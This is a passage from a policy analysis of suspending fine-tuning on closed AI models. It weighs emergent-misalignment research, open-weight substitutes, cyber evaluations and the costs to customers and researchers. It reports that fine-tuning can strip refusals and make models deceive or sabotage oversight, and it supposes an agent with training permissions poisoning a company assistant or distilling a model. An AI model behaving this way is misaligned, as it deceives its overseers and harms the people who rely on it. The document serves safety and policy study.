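where r is how often the base model misbehaves and r′ is how often the derivative does. If a model deceives in 20 percent of its answers before training and 60 percent afterwards, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, meaning that it has moved half of the way to the worst possible result. The average over all behaviours and datasets ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama-3.3-70B, which Foundry also offers for training, came second at 0.306.

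Schreiber and Goldstein claim that larger models are more susceptible, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. Domingues and colleagues included wrong advice and other material besides code, and in their models insecure code produced a rate of zero on Betley's eight questions. They also tested no model above 70 billion weights. The two newest models in their set were the least affected, which would be good news for current services if it held generally. However, they suspect that the adapter reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, and neither team tested GPT-5.

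In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but Rao and colleagues found that such quick recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers.

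#### What this means for a training service

An ordinary customer is unlikely to upload thousands of deliberately bad answers. Wang and colleagues also trained on natural, human-written data, and found broad misalignment only where the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Domingues and colleagues trained on matching versions of nearly all their datasets, with good answers in place of bad ones, and these versions had almost no effect.

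Training on rewards deserves more attention because it is the only kind of fine-tuning offered for GPT-5. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became broadly misaligned without being shown any bad examples. That grader was deliberately wrong, so the reward hacking that Microsoft warns about is a more realistic case. Reward hacking on real coding tasks did not make a model broadly misaligned, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. A customer could cause this unintentionally by writing a bad grader.

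Gentler measures than a suspension would prevent much of this misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of its task. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. This is harder on a hosted service, because Foundry normally saves a checkpoint only after a full pass through the data, and their runs lasted a single pass. They had no intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate sharply instead. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of task performance. A provider could limit the learning rate on every job.

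Providers' tests can miss misaligned derivatives, which bears on the decision to suspend. Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair misaligned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with harmless data, either mixed into the original training data or added later. The repaired models looked aligned on standard tests but could still misbehave in contexts that resembled the training that had misaligned them. A circuit breaker that relied on failed safety evaluations would miss such derivatives, however many the provider tested. Random variation is less of a problem, because averaging over many derivatives would smooth it out. Fraser and colleagues found that the same model, data and settings could give a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random starting value.

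Broad misalignment also does not always need training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which bad medical or security examples in the prompt produced it at rates of 2 to 17 percent. A suspension that leaves inference running would not affect this.

### Adding a dangerous skill

A model that no longer refuses requests is still limited by its abilities. An attacker who needs more help than it can give has to train it to be better at a dangerous skill, and there is little evidence that a customer could do this. The studies above measured whether models would comply with harmful requests or behave badly. None of them measured whether training had given a model a dangerous ability it lacked, and Qi and colleagues say they did not assess how practical the harmful answers were. Of the eight behaviours Domingues and colleagues measured, help with chemical, biological, radiological and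 nuclear weapons rose least, with no model's average above 0.176, but that score also measures compliance rather than ability.

For some skills, the base model may already contain the knowledge an attacker needs, in which case fine-tuning only has to remove the refusals. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

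If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to supply it. Supervised training requires correct answers, which a novice could not write, and an expert who could write them has less need of the model. Training on rewards depends less on having correct answers, and Accordance's gain on tax work suggests that it can bring large improvements in a narrow field. But it works by making successful attempts more frequent, so it does little for a model that never succeeds. The customer must also be able to recognise success. Software can check whether a program works, but checking a laboratory procedure may require a laboratory. Cyberattack skills therefore seem easier to train in this way than weapons biology.

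A suspension would probably interrupt attempts to raise a model's skill more than attempts to remove its refusals. Raising a skill usually takes several rounds of training, testing and correction, so a suspension is more likely to come before the attacker has finished. He would be left with his latest checkpoint and his data. The closed models available for fine-tuning are at least a generation old, so he may have been working toward a level of skill that newer models have without fine-tuning.

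### AI agents that use a training service

Misuse of a training service by an agent is hypothetical, but it would require no new technology. An agent with the right permissions can upload a file and start a job as a person can, and a company that let an agent manage its fine-tuning would have granted those permissions.

Such an agent could alter a model that other people rely on, for example by preparing slanted training data for the next version of the company's assistant. It could also use distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model to imitate them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists distillation among the main threats connected with open-weight models, though it doesn't attribute the threat specifically to agents. The copy may inherit faults as well as abilities. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Cloud and colleagues that found misalignment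 passing from one model to another through distillation.

An agent would gain less from copying on a closed service than the word suggests, because it could not move the copy off the provider's servers and the provider could delete it. Altering a trusted assistant seems more dangerous, since people would keep using it.

A suspension would handle this case fairly well, because the provider could refuse every new job without working out whether a person or an agent submitted it. Exempting approved customers would weaken the suspension, since an agent inside an approved company would keep its access. As long as inference stays available, an agent could still collect a closed model's answers and use them to train an open-weight model elsewhere.

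## Substitutes: fine-tuning open-weight models and prompting newer closed ones

A customer who can no longer fine-tune a closed model has two main alternatives: fine-tuning an open-weight model or giving a newer closed model better instructions. A suspension prevents misuse only where both are less useful to an attacker than the suspended service was. That depends partly on cost and convenience, but mostly on how capable the models are.

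### What it takes to switch

Preparing the data is often the slowest part of fine-tuning, and a customer who switches to an open-weight model has already done it. A customer who uses reinforcement learning can keep the same tasks and grader, even if the grader is a closed model, because a suspension of fine-tuning doesn't stop inference.

The next step is to download a model. One with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at the usual two bytes per weight and downloads in about two minutes at one gigabit per second. The strongest open models are much larger. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranked Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro as the three most capable open models in April. The first two have about a trillion weights each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Even at one byte per weight, Kimi K2.6 takes up about 1,000 GB and would take more than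 two hours to download at the same speed.

The customer also needs graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory for the whole model and some working space. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. An 8-billion-weight model fits on one H100 if training adjusts only an adapter. Kimi K2.6 would fill more than twelve H100s, so in practice the customer would have to rent two servers with eight GPUs each.

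Free software handles the training, and someone who has fine-tuned before could probably train a small model within a day. Spreading a trillion-weight model over two servers is harder, and a newcomer might lose days to failed runs. A suspension would cause that person a real delay, unless they pay a company to do the work.

### What a job costs

A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a model is

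C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it reads during training. The estimate assumes that training adjusts every weight, so it somewhat overstates the work for an adapter. Suppose the customer has 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and trains on them three times, which makes D 3 million. Suppose also that a GPU performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour. Actual speeds and rents vary, but the results below scale in proportion.

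For the 8-billion-weight model, C is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take eight minutes on one GPU and cost 40 cents. Renting the GPU for two hours, to allow for loading the model, testing it and repeating a failed run, would cost $6.

Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, so it needs just four times as much computation. Memory is the expensive part, because the customer has to rent all sixteen GPUs for as long as the model is loaded. A four-hour session would cost $192.

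Training on rewards costs more because the model has to write many attempts at each task. With 100 tasks, 16 attempts at each in every round, 20 rounds and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would produce 320 million tokens, about a hundred times as much text as in the first job. On Kimi K2.6, that could cost a few thousand dollars.

None of these sums would stop a determined attacker, but price was no barrier on the closed service either. Gomes notes that Qi's team paid OpenAI less than $0.20 for one of the jobs that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

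Keeping a large derivative available costs more than training it. Sixteen GPUs at $3 an hour cost about $35,000 a month, so a small business would normally choose a smaller model or share a base model with other customers through a host. An attacker who needs a derivative for only one evening can avoid most of that expense by renting the GPUs for just those hours.

### Hosted services for open-weight models

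Several companies fine-tune open-weight models for a fee, and some give the customer the trained model. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* describes a service that Crusoe, an American cloud company, announced in July 2026. The customer picks an open-weight model, uploads a dataset, accepts or changes the suggested settings and submits the job. Crusoe finds the GPUs, restarts the job if hardware fails and stops charging when the model stops improving. The available models include some from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and gpt-oss families.

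The procedure on Crusoe is nearly the same as on Foundry or at OpenAI until the job ends. OpenAI keeps a customer's adapter on its own servers, while Crusoe returns the trained weights in a standard file format, so the customer can run them anywhere. Crusoe can refuse the customer's next job, but it cannot control a copy the customer has downloaded. It also keeps a record linking each trained model to its data and settings, which could help an investigator.

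A suspension limited to closed models would not affect this service or the open-weight models Microsoft offers. If an order also covered hosted fine-tuning of open models, it would stop people who lack the skill to train a model themselves. Anyone else could rent GPUs from a cloud company that supplies only the machine and may not know what runs on it. Providers outside the order's jurisdiction would also remain available.

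Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people into places where nobody is watching. The essay is about restricting open-weight models, and much of its evidence concerns other kinds of evasion. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and 69 percent of the organisations in a Gartner survey knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Neither figure measures what fine-tuning customers would do. But the argument fits fine-tuning too, because OpenAI can inspect an uploaded file and monitor the fine-tuned model, but can do neither once the customer moves to a downloaded model.

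### The models customers can tune, compared with open ones

Closed services mostly offer older models for fine-tuning, such as GPT-5, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, so these are the relevant comparison for open-weight models. Debates about open-weight models usually compare them with the newest closed models, which are ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open model had trailed the best closed one by an average of four months since January.

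Epoch's finding rests on its Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. For each benchmark Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of the general form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. Fitting all models and benchmarks together puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points went roughly with a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete, as measured by the research group METR.

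The next table gives scores that Epoch AI had published by August 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro represents the Gemini 2.5 generation, which Google has opened to fine-tuning. The GPT-4o score is for a slightly later version than the one customers can fine-tune.

| Model | Weights | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | June 2026 | 152.7 | 149.0 to 159.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | April 2026 | 151.4 | 148.6 to 158.0 |
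| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3 to 156.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | April 2026 | 149.7 | 146.9 to 156.9 |
| o4-mini | closed | April 2025 | 146.5 | 143.4 to 153.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | June 2025 | 146.2 | 143.4 to 152.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | July 2025 | 145.0 | 141.9 to 151.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | August 2025 | 140.6 | 135.5 to 146.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | closed | April 2025 | 137.5 | 135.3 to 142.0 |
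| GPT-4o | closed | November 2024 | 129.3 | 127.0 to 133.3 |

The best open models are about level with GPT-5 and probably ahead of everything else that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune. On the index, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores less than 3 points above GPT-5, which is well within the uncertainty, but 6 points above o4-mini and 15 above GPT-4.1. By the rule of thumb from the index's launch, a 15-point lead would mean being able to complete tasks about eight times as long.

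A customer doesn't need a trillion-weight model to beat GPT-4.1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 3 points higher, though the ranges overlap. Epoch also gives a score of 144.1 to Qwen 3.5 Flash, which it identifies as the hosted form of a model with 35 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a model of that size takes up less than 18 GB and can run on a high-end gaming card. This fits an older finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the frontier by a year or less.

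#### Whether the scores flatter open models

Epoch warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks, which would make the real gap with closed models larger than the index suggests. If benchmark tuning had added 5 points to GLM-5.2's score, its true level would be 147.7, below GPT-5 but still slightly above o4-mini. If it had added 8, GLM-5.2 would fall below o4-mini but still beat GPT-4.1 by 7 points. Benchmark tuning could therefore change how GLM-5.2 ranks against the two reasoning models, o4-mini and GPT-5, but hardly affects the comparison with the GPT-4 models.

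The four-month figure also depends on a test that is generous to open models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the latest date at which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them on repeated samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

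A rougher check gives a similar answer. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since September 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. Epoch's index puts GLM-5.2 further behind, more than 3 points below GPT-5.4.

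The choice among these estimates makes little difference for a suspension, because under all of them open models are ahead of the newest closed model that customers can tune. Open models are ahead if their lag behind the frontier is shorter than the time since that closed model was at the frontier. The closed model is GPT-5, which was at the frontier when it came out in August 2025, 15 months before November 2026. The lag is seven months or less in every estimate above. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites older estimates of 6 to 12 months, which are also shorter than 15.

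The conclusion would reverse if Microsoft opened fine-tuning of a model released last month, because A in the same inequality would drop to one. A suspension would then again remove something that open models could not replace.

### Cyber skills

General scores can hide differences in dangerous skills, so tests on cyberattacks are more useful here. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute's earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months.

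AISI ran two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, breaking cryptography and attacking websites, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

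Opus 4.5 is newer than GPT-5, and the two score almost equally on Epoch's index. AISI's results therefore support the view that an attacker loses little cyber capability by moving from GPT-5 to GLM-5.2. The support is indirect because the results don't include a fine-tuned GPT-5. The simulated network also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on this network than both GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of open model matters.

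The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI used other hosts for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

In later assessments, open models remained behind the strongest closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar verdict on that model, which came out in July. In October, Epoch AI used its own cyber index to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

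An open model that lags behind the frontier can still be dangerous. That same month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Where the closed service is still ahead

GPT-5 is the clearest exception. Its scores are too close to GLM-5.2's to separate, and Microsoft offers reward training on it as a finished service. A customer who moved to GLM-5.2 would have to build an equivalent system or find a host that offers one, and Crusoe's announcement mentions LoRA training but no reward method. For someone trying to raise a model's skill, having a finished service may matter more than a few points on an index. But Microsoft approves each GPT-5 customer, so it has already vetted the people who would lose the most.

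Claude may be another exception, depending on the version. Opus 4.6, for example, scores 155.6 on Epoch's index, about 3 points above GLM-5.2, while an older and smaller Claude would score below GLM-5.2. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reported that businesses could still tune Claude through Amazon and Gemini through Google in May 2026.

Private arrangements could matter more than either substitute. OpenAI's wind-down covers self-serve fine-tuning, which customers start without help from OpenAI's staff. A large company or a government could still negotiate a customised version of a frontier model. GPT-5.5 scores 158.6, about 6 points above GLM-5.2, and no open model available in August 2026 could have replaced a tuned version of it. Such customers would be few and well known to the developer, so misuse would more likely come from a stolen account or a dishonest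 employee. An order that mentioned only public fine-tuning services would cover neither.

Open models are also weaker at difficult reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the top three open models scored 34 to 36 percent in April, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.5. This gap strengthens the case for a suspension only if customers can fine-tune a model as good as GPT-5.5.

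Finally, an AI agent trying to corrupt a company's assistant could not do so by fine-tuning an open model instead, because the company's staff would go on using the assistant on Foundry.

### How much fine-tuning added to gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a well-equipped attacker could do with one by training it to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) reports that the trained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The trained model may have slightly improved on the biology capabilities of other open models of the time, but it did not substantially advance them.

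OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the models, so it had an interest in the outcome. But it also had a motive to find any serious problem before the public did, and few attackers could match its expert staff and computing power.

The study suggests that the base model matters more than the fine-tuning. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.6 and o3 scores 147.1, and determined training on the dangerous subjects did not close the gap between them. If this holds more generally, an attacker gains more by starting with a stronger model than by keeping access to a training service. By mid-2026, some of the stronger models were open-weight.

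The study's reassuring conclusion is also out of date, because GLM-5.2 scores more than 5 points above o3 without further training. Repeating OpenAI's test on GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 would give much better evidence of what a suspension would leave available today.

### Open models that resist tampering

An attacker refused by a closed service could fine-tune an open model instead, because in 2026 open models could not reliably keep their safeguards under further training. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them sufficiently laborious. According to Gomes, AISI found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to defeat existing protections.

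An attacker may not need to train a model. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and they cite others tuned for specific malicious tasks. Open-weight models without this tuning are often permissive too. Safeguards barely impeded AISI's cyber tests, where only DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals got in the way.

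The most promising defence is for developers to filter dangerous material out of the text from which a model first learns, so that it never acquires the knowledge. An attacker who removes the model's refusals then gains little. Casper and colleagues report that filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and that one method used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. That method also removed many harmless documents.

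Filtering appears to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little to make refusals durable or to keep out narrow scientific topics, and Wallace's team found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because attacking and defending a system require overlapping knowledge.

If filtering spread, suspending closed fine-tuning would become more useful against biological threats than against cyberattacks. But filtering would take time to spread, every important open-weight developer would have to adopt it, and it would not change the models already in circulation. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

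### Prompting a newer closed model

The other substitute, prompting a newer closed model, needs no training, so a suspension of fine-tuning would not affect it. A customer writes detailed instructions, adds a few examples of good answers and sends them with every request. If the task depends on company documents, software can search them for relevant passages and add those to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

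OpenAI's stated reason for ending fine-tuning was that prompting newer models is now a good substitute. In an email that Sawers quotes, the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". A year earlier, in a report for businesses, OpenAI had compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

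OpenAI has a commercial interest in this explanation because it moves customers to its newer models, which a customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained had brought large price rises in 2026. Sawers wrote for Tessl, which sells tools for managing what goes into a prompt. But people who work with these systems made similar points. Rinat Abdullin, who founded the consultancy BitGN, argued that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with good prompts and quality control. He thought one common form of document retrieval was declining for the same reasons.

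OpenAI's customers will soon have to use a substitute. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, along with all models fine-tuned from them, on 14 January 2027. It named GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers cannot fine-tune that model. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day, 6 January, can use the result at OpenAI for eight days. An emergency suspension in the final weeks before the shutdown would therefore deprive OpenAI's customers, including any attackers, of very little.

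For misuse, the value of prompting a newer closed model depends on whether it refuses. A fraudster whose requests look harmless does better with GPT-5.5 than with a tuned GPT-4.1, since GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher. Someone who needs a model that never refuses would do better with an open model than by prompting a closed one. Neither substitute gives an attacker both frontier ability and no refusals, but an old closed model with its safety training removed would not have done so either.

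### Tasks that still need training

Prompting has not replaced fine-tuning everywhere. The simplest remaining reason is cost at high volume. A long prompt adds to the price of every request, while a fine-tuned model needs only a short one. If training costs F, a prompted request costs p and a request to the tuned model costs t, training pays for itself after

n = F / (p − t)

requests. With F at $500, p at 0.4 cents and t at 0.2 cents, n is 250,000. A busy customer-service system could pass that in a week, while a small firm might never reach it. Hourly hosting fees push the figure higher. A small tuned model may also answer faster than a large one with a long prompt, which matters in a telephone system or a coding tool.

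Other tasks are hard to describe in words. An expert may recognise a good answer without being able to state the rule behind it, and the thousands of examples needed to show the rule may not fit in a prompt. Training on rewards also lets a model find methods that nobody has written down.

Advanced companies are expanding their own model training. Laurie Voss, of the AI monitoring company Arize, wrote that the field had split. A small group of companies, including the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models continuously on results from their own products, with specialist teams and their own GPU clusters. Everyone else has moved to improving prompts, tools and tests. The companies that most need training can therefore manage without a hosted fine-tuning service, and so could a well-funded state attacker.

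The people who depend most on hosted fine-tuning fall between these groups. They have enough data to benefit from training but no team to run it. Services such as Crusoe's are designed for them, so many would probably switch to open models within days if closed fine-tuning were suspended.

### Whether customers moved in June 2026

The sudden loss of Claude Fable 5 on 12 June might have shown how quickly customers turn to open models. Interest in open models clearly rose. 李 (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, on the Chinese technology site IT168, that shares linked to China's open-model developers jumped the following Monday. Models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and MiniMax were among the most used that month on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and ranked above some closed competitors.

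That ranking comes without figures for the weeks before the shutdown, so it does not show that the shutdown caused a shift, and other things were changing at the same time. Yash Patel, who runs the AI company Applied Compute, said he had heard more interest in the past month than in the whole of the previous year, and most of that month came before the shutdown. He also said rising prices for advanced models were leading businesses to try cheaper ones. By Epoch's dates, the open model Kimi K2.7 Code came out on the day of the shutdown and another, GLM-5.2, four days later, so some customers would have tried them even without the shutdown.

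Even a clear rise on OpenRouter would be weak evidence about fine-tuning, because it would measure requests to finished models. Someone who lost access to Fable could switch to another model by changing one line of software, whereas a fine-tuning customer has to train and test a replacement first.

OpenAI's wind-down is a better test because it affects only fine-tuning and follows announced dates. If customers are moving to open-weight models, companies that host fine-tuning for those models should have seen more new training jobs after 2 July 2026, when OpenAI turned away inactive customers, and should see another rise around 6 January 2027. Job counts from Microsoft or Crusoe for those weeks would show how many customers switch to fine-tuning open models and how many just write longer prompts.

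## What defenders and legitimate users would lose

Closed fine-tuning services have few direct customers, but some of those customers serve very large numbers of people. davevoutila reports hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Microsoft Foundry, which suggests heavy use by each customer. If 500 customers had processed 2 trillion tokens, the average would be 4 billion, enough for about 4 million requests of 1,000 tokens. In an emergency, a provider could plausibly phone every customer, but not the people who use those customers' chatbots, most of whom don't know that anyone fine-tuned the model.

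### Who fine-tunes closed models

The customers Microsoft names mostly wanted a model to do one repetitive task faster or more cheaply. AliciaFrame (2025), in *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*, reports that Docusign, the electronic-signature company, cut its cost per document by more than half and got answers twice as fast. Discovery Bank merged three steps of its banking assistant into one. A manager there said response times had fallen from five or six seconds to one and a half to two, which he called a 50 percent reduction, though his figures come to about two-thirds. In an earlier announcement, Microsoft said that DraftWise, which makes contract software for lawyers, had improved its search results by 30 percent through reward training on its own legal data. These claims come from Microsoft, which sells the service, and neither post compares the fine-tuned model with a carefully prompted one.

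Some of Microsoft's showcase customers would not be affected by a suspension of fine-tuning for closed models. For example, the property company CoStar tuned Ministral-3B, a small open-weight model, for the home search on its site Homes.com.

Independent evidence suggests that even among companies with AI products in service, only a minority fine-tune models. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose AI agents were in full or pilot use. Seventeen teams used closed models, and 14 of the 20 did no fine-tuning. Five trained on examples, three of them only for selected business clients, and one used a model trained on rewards. Four of the five that trained on examples combined the result with untuned models, so a suspension would freeze only part of their product. Teams said that fine-tuning took a lot of work and that they had to repeat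 it whenever the provider changed the base model.

The interviewers began with their own professional contacts, and they do not present their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They finished in November 2025, six months before OpenAI began closing its service, so the share of companies tuning closed models has probably fallen since.

The teams that did fine-tune often had a need that prompting could not meet. Of the four with strict limits on response time, three had tuned their models. Another need is style. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) found that training on 100 examples gave a more natural conversational tone than written instructions did. In the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who creates fictional characters with a tuned GPT-4.1 complained that prompts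 and document retrieval fell short in the same way. But the tone study got its result with a small open-weight model as well as two closed ones, so these users could move to open models. According to the study, the main difficulty with open models is deployment. Its sponsor, Restack, sells deployment software, but the difficulty is real for a company with no one to run a server.

### Days, weeks and months

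Microsoft's customer stories measure the benefit of having a fine-tuned model, not the benefit of being able to train another one this month. Docusign would lose its savings if its fine-tuned model stopped working. As long as inference continues, it would lose only the improvements it would have made during the suspension.

Most customers would lose almost nothing in the first few days. A fault at OpenAI in September 2025 had a similar effect on a smaller scale. For several hours new fine-tuning jobs could start but not finish, while the company's status page (OpenAI (2025)) reported that existing fine-tuned models were unaffected. Some Foundry customers even accept delays in exchange for half-price training on spare capacity, where Microsoft may interrupt jobs and resume them later. The suspension would hurt some customers early, namely those about to launch a product or halfway through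 a series of training runs they need to compare.

Some weeks into a suspension, mistakes in fine-tuned models would begin to matter. A company that changes its refund policy can put the new policy in the prompt, but a bad habit the model learned from its training examples is harder to fix without more fine-tuning. The company can return to an earlier checkpoint, if it kept one without the fault, or use the base model with a longer prompt and accept slower answers.

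A suspension would be most harmful when a derivative is already unsafe. Suppose a school discovers that its tutoring chatbot no longer refuses some requests that it should. The school could not retrain the chatbot during a suspension, so it would have to filter the answers or withdraw the chatbot from pupils. The suspension could therefore keep an unsafe model in use for longer. The provider could make an exception for repairs, but a repair is further training of an existing derivative, and an attacker could describe a malicious job the same way. It would be safer for the provider to make the repair itself, using its own data.

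Still, many customers had planned to go much longer than a few weeks without retraining. Microsoft's February 2026 schedule said that training of the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini would end when each base model retired, and that fine-tuned models would then run for another year. Microsoft later extended training for existing customers, but those who had accepted the February terms expected to use an unchanged model for that year. A freeze of a few weeks would mainly hurt customers whose data changes quickly, such as a bank that uses a tuned model to spot new kinds of fraud.

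Customers would have to migrate over several months, and most of that work is testing. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, tests and surrounding software become fitted to one model's behaviour. Even a better model can break a working product, so one team kept old models running beside new ones. Three-quarters of the teams had no formal set of test questions and relied on user feedback, expert opinion or trials of two versions side by side. They would need weeks of real use to tell whether a replacement was as good. OpenAI is also withdrawing its own testing tool, Evals. According to the company's retirement list, existing tests become read-only on 31 October 2026 and the platform shuts down on 30 November.

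For OpenAI's customers, a suspension would only bring forward the end of new fine-tuning jobs, which OpenAI will stop accepting on 6 January 2027. Foundry's customers would bear the full loss from a long suspension, because training there was due to continue for longer.

### Security teams

A security team might fine-tune a model to sort alerts, recognise phishing emails or describe suspicious code in the format its analysts use. The work involves huge volumes of text and needs quick answers, which can make training worthwhile. Attackers change their methods, so the team has to keep retraining the model on new examples. That need would probably be greatest during the wave of attacks that prompted the suspension.

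It is unclear how many teams rely on closed derivatives for this. None of the customers named in Microsoft's two posts uses its tuned model for security work. Most of the tasks could move to open-weight models, since a small model can sort alerts and many companies would rather keep security logs on their own machines. A team without the staff to run a model would struggle to switch during a new attack. It could put examples of the attack into the prompt for a week or two, but requests would be slower and more expensive.

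The largest reported gains for defenders came from finished models. InfoQ (2026) reported that by June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. This work depends on inference, which would continue during a suspension of fine-tuning.

### Safety researchers

Researchers who study how fine-tuning changes closed models have more to lose than security teams, because they can't answer some of their questions without these services. Outside researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to show that a customer could remove the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

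Much of the follow-up work is better done on open-weight models, regardless of a suspension. Researchers with the weights can examine the model's internals and test repair methods that a closed service does not allow.

Outside researchers cannot learn from an open model whether a closed provider's protections work. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini became safer after training that made open models less safe, and they could only have found this by testing OpenAI's own service. Results on open models may also not carry over to closed ones, as the mixed results with insecure code showed. During a suspension, the provider's own staff could keep testing, but outsiders would have to trust the results without being able to check them.

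OpenAI's wind-down has already done much of this damage. Research groups that had never used the service have been unable to start since May 2026. The 60-day rule in July probably shut out some experienced groups too, because an academic team may train models for a paper and then leave them idle. When OpenAI retires the base models, the derivatives described in published papers will disappear, and the researchers who made them will be unable to test them again. After OpenAI stops taking new jobs in January, an emergency suspension there would do little harm to safety research. A suspension could still stop researchers from fine-tuning GPT-5 through Microsoft, if Microsoft had approved any to do so.

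### Whether the burden falls on the wrong people

A common objection to restrictions of this kind is that they bind only those who obey rules. An attacker who loses access to a closed fine-tuning service can download an open-weight model the same evening. To switch to a new AI company, a hospital's software supplier needs a contract that protects patient records, a privacy review, and often new tests before clinicians may rely on the new model.

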